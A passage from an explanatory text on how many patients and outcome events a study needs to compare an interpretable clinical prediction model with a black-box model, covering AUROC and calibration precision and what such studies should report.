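Most papers would count the second row as a significant advantage for the black box and the last row as no significant difference. Only the upper limit matters to a hospital that prefers the interpretable model, because the hospital wouldn't object if that model turned out to be better.

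Showing that a loss is small takes at least as many patients as detecting one. If the true loss is zero, the correlation is 0.9 and one patient in ten has the outcome, a study needs about 1,160 events for an 80% chance that the upper confidence limit on the loss falls below a margin of 0.01. If the true loss is 0.005, still within the margin, it needs about 4,650 events, or 46,500 test patients. Few hospitals have that many, so most will have to accept a wider margin or pool their data with others.

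### Sample size and reporting

Rules of thumb for testing a prediction model give much smaller sample sizes. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. These numbers are for measuring one model. If two models have AUROCs near 0.80 and a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the difference between their AUROCs is about ±0.024 with 100 events and ±0.017 with 200.

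Estimating calibration precisely takes more patients than estimating AUROC. In simulations of a model for blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that with 100 events, the interval for AUROC had a total width of 0.09, while the interval for the calibration slope had a width of 0.46. With 200 events, the interval for the slope was still 0.33 wide. A model with a measured slope of 1 could therefore still predict risks that are clearly too extreme or not extreme enough.

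Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise calculating the number of patients needed to validate each model in each setting. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 347 patients would be enough to measure AUROC to within about ±0.05, but measuring the calibration slope to within ±0.15 would require 949, including 408 with the outcome. A study that compares the calibration of an interpretable model and a black box needs at least this precision for both models.

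Training sets are often too small as well. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the 94 regression models for which a recommended minimum sample size could be calculated, 73% had used fewer patients than that. Setting aside a large test set leaves even fewer patients for training, which is a good reason to use cross-validation with a suitable statistical test when a study has only a few hundred events.

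A reader can judge a comparison if the paper reports:

- the difference in AUROC between the best interpretable model and the best black box, with a paired interval and the margin that the researchers fixed in advance;
- the number of test patients with the outcome, and how many models the researchers tried on them;
- for cross-validation, the number of folds and repeats, the name of the test, and whether it used one value per fold, per repeat or per patient;
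- the calibration of both models, with intervals;
- the results of both models at other hospitals.

With results from several hospitals, researchers can also see whether the gap depends on local patients and records. For two to five data sets, Zeng and colleagues suggest running a valid test on each and checking whether the same model usually predicts better. With more than five, researchers can formally test the differences across data sets, but this has little power with fewer than ten. A hospital that will use the model only on its own patients doesn't need results from other hospitals, but it still needs enough of its own patients to measure the difference.
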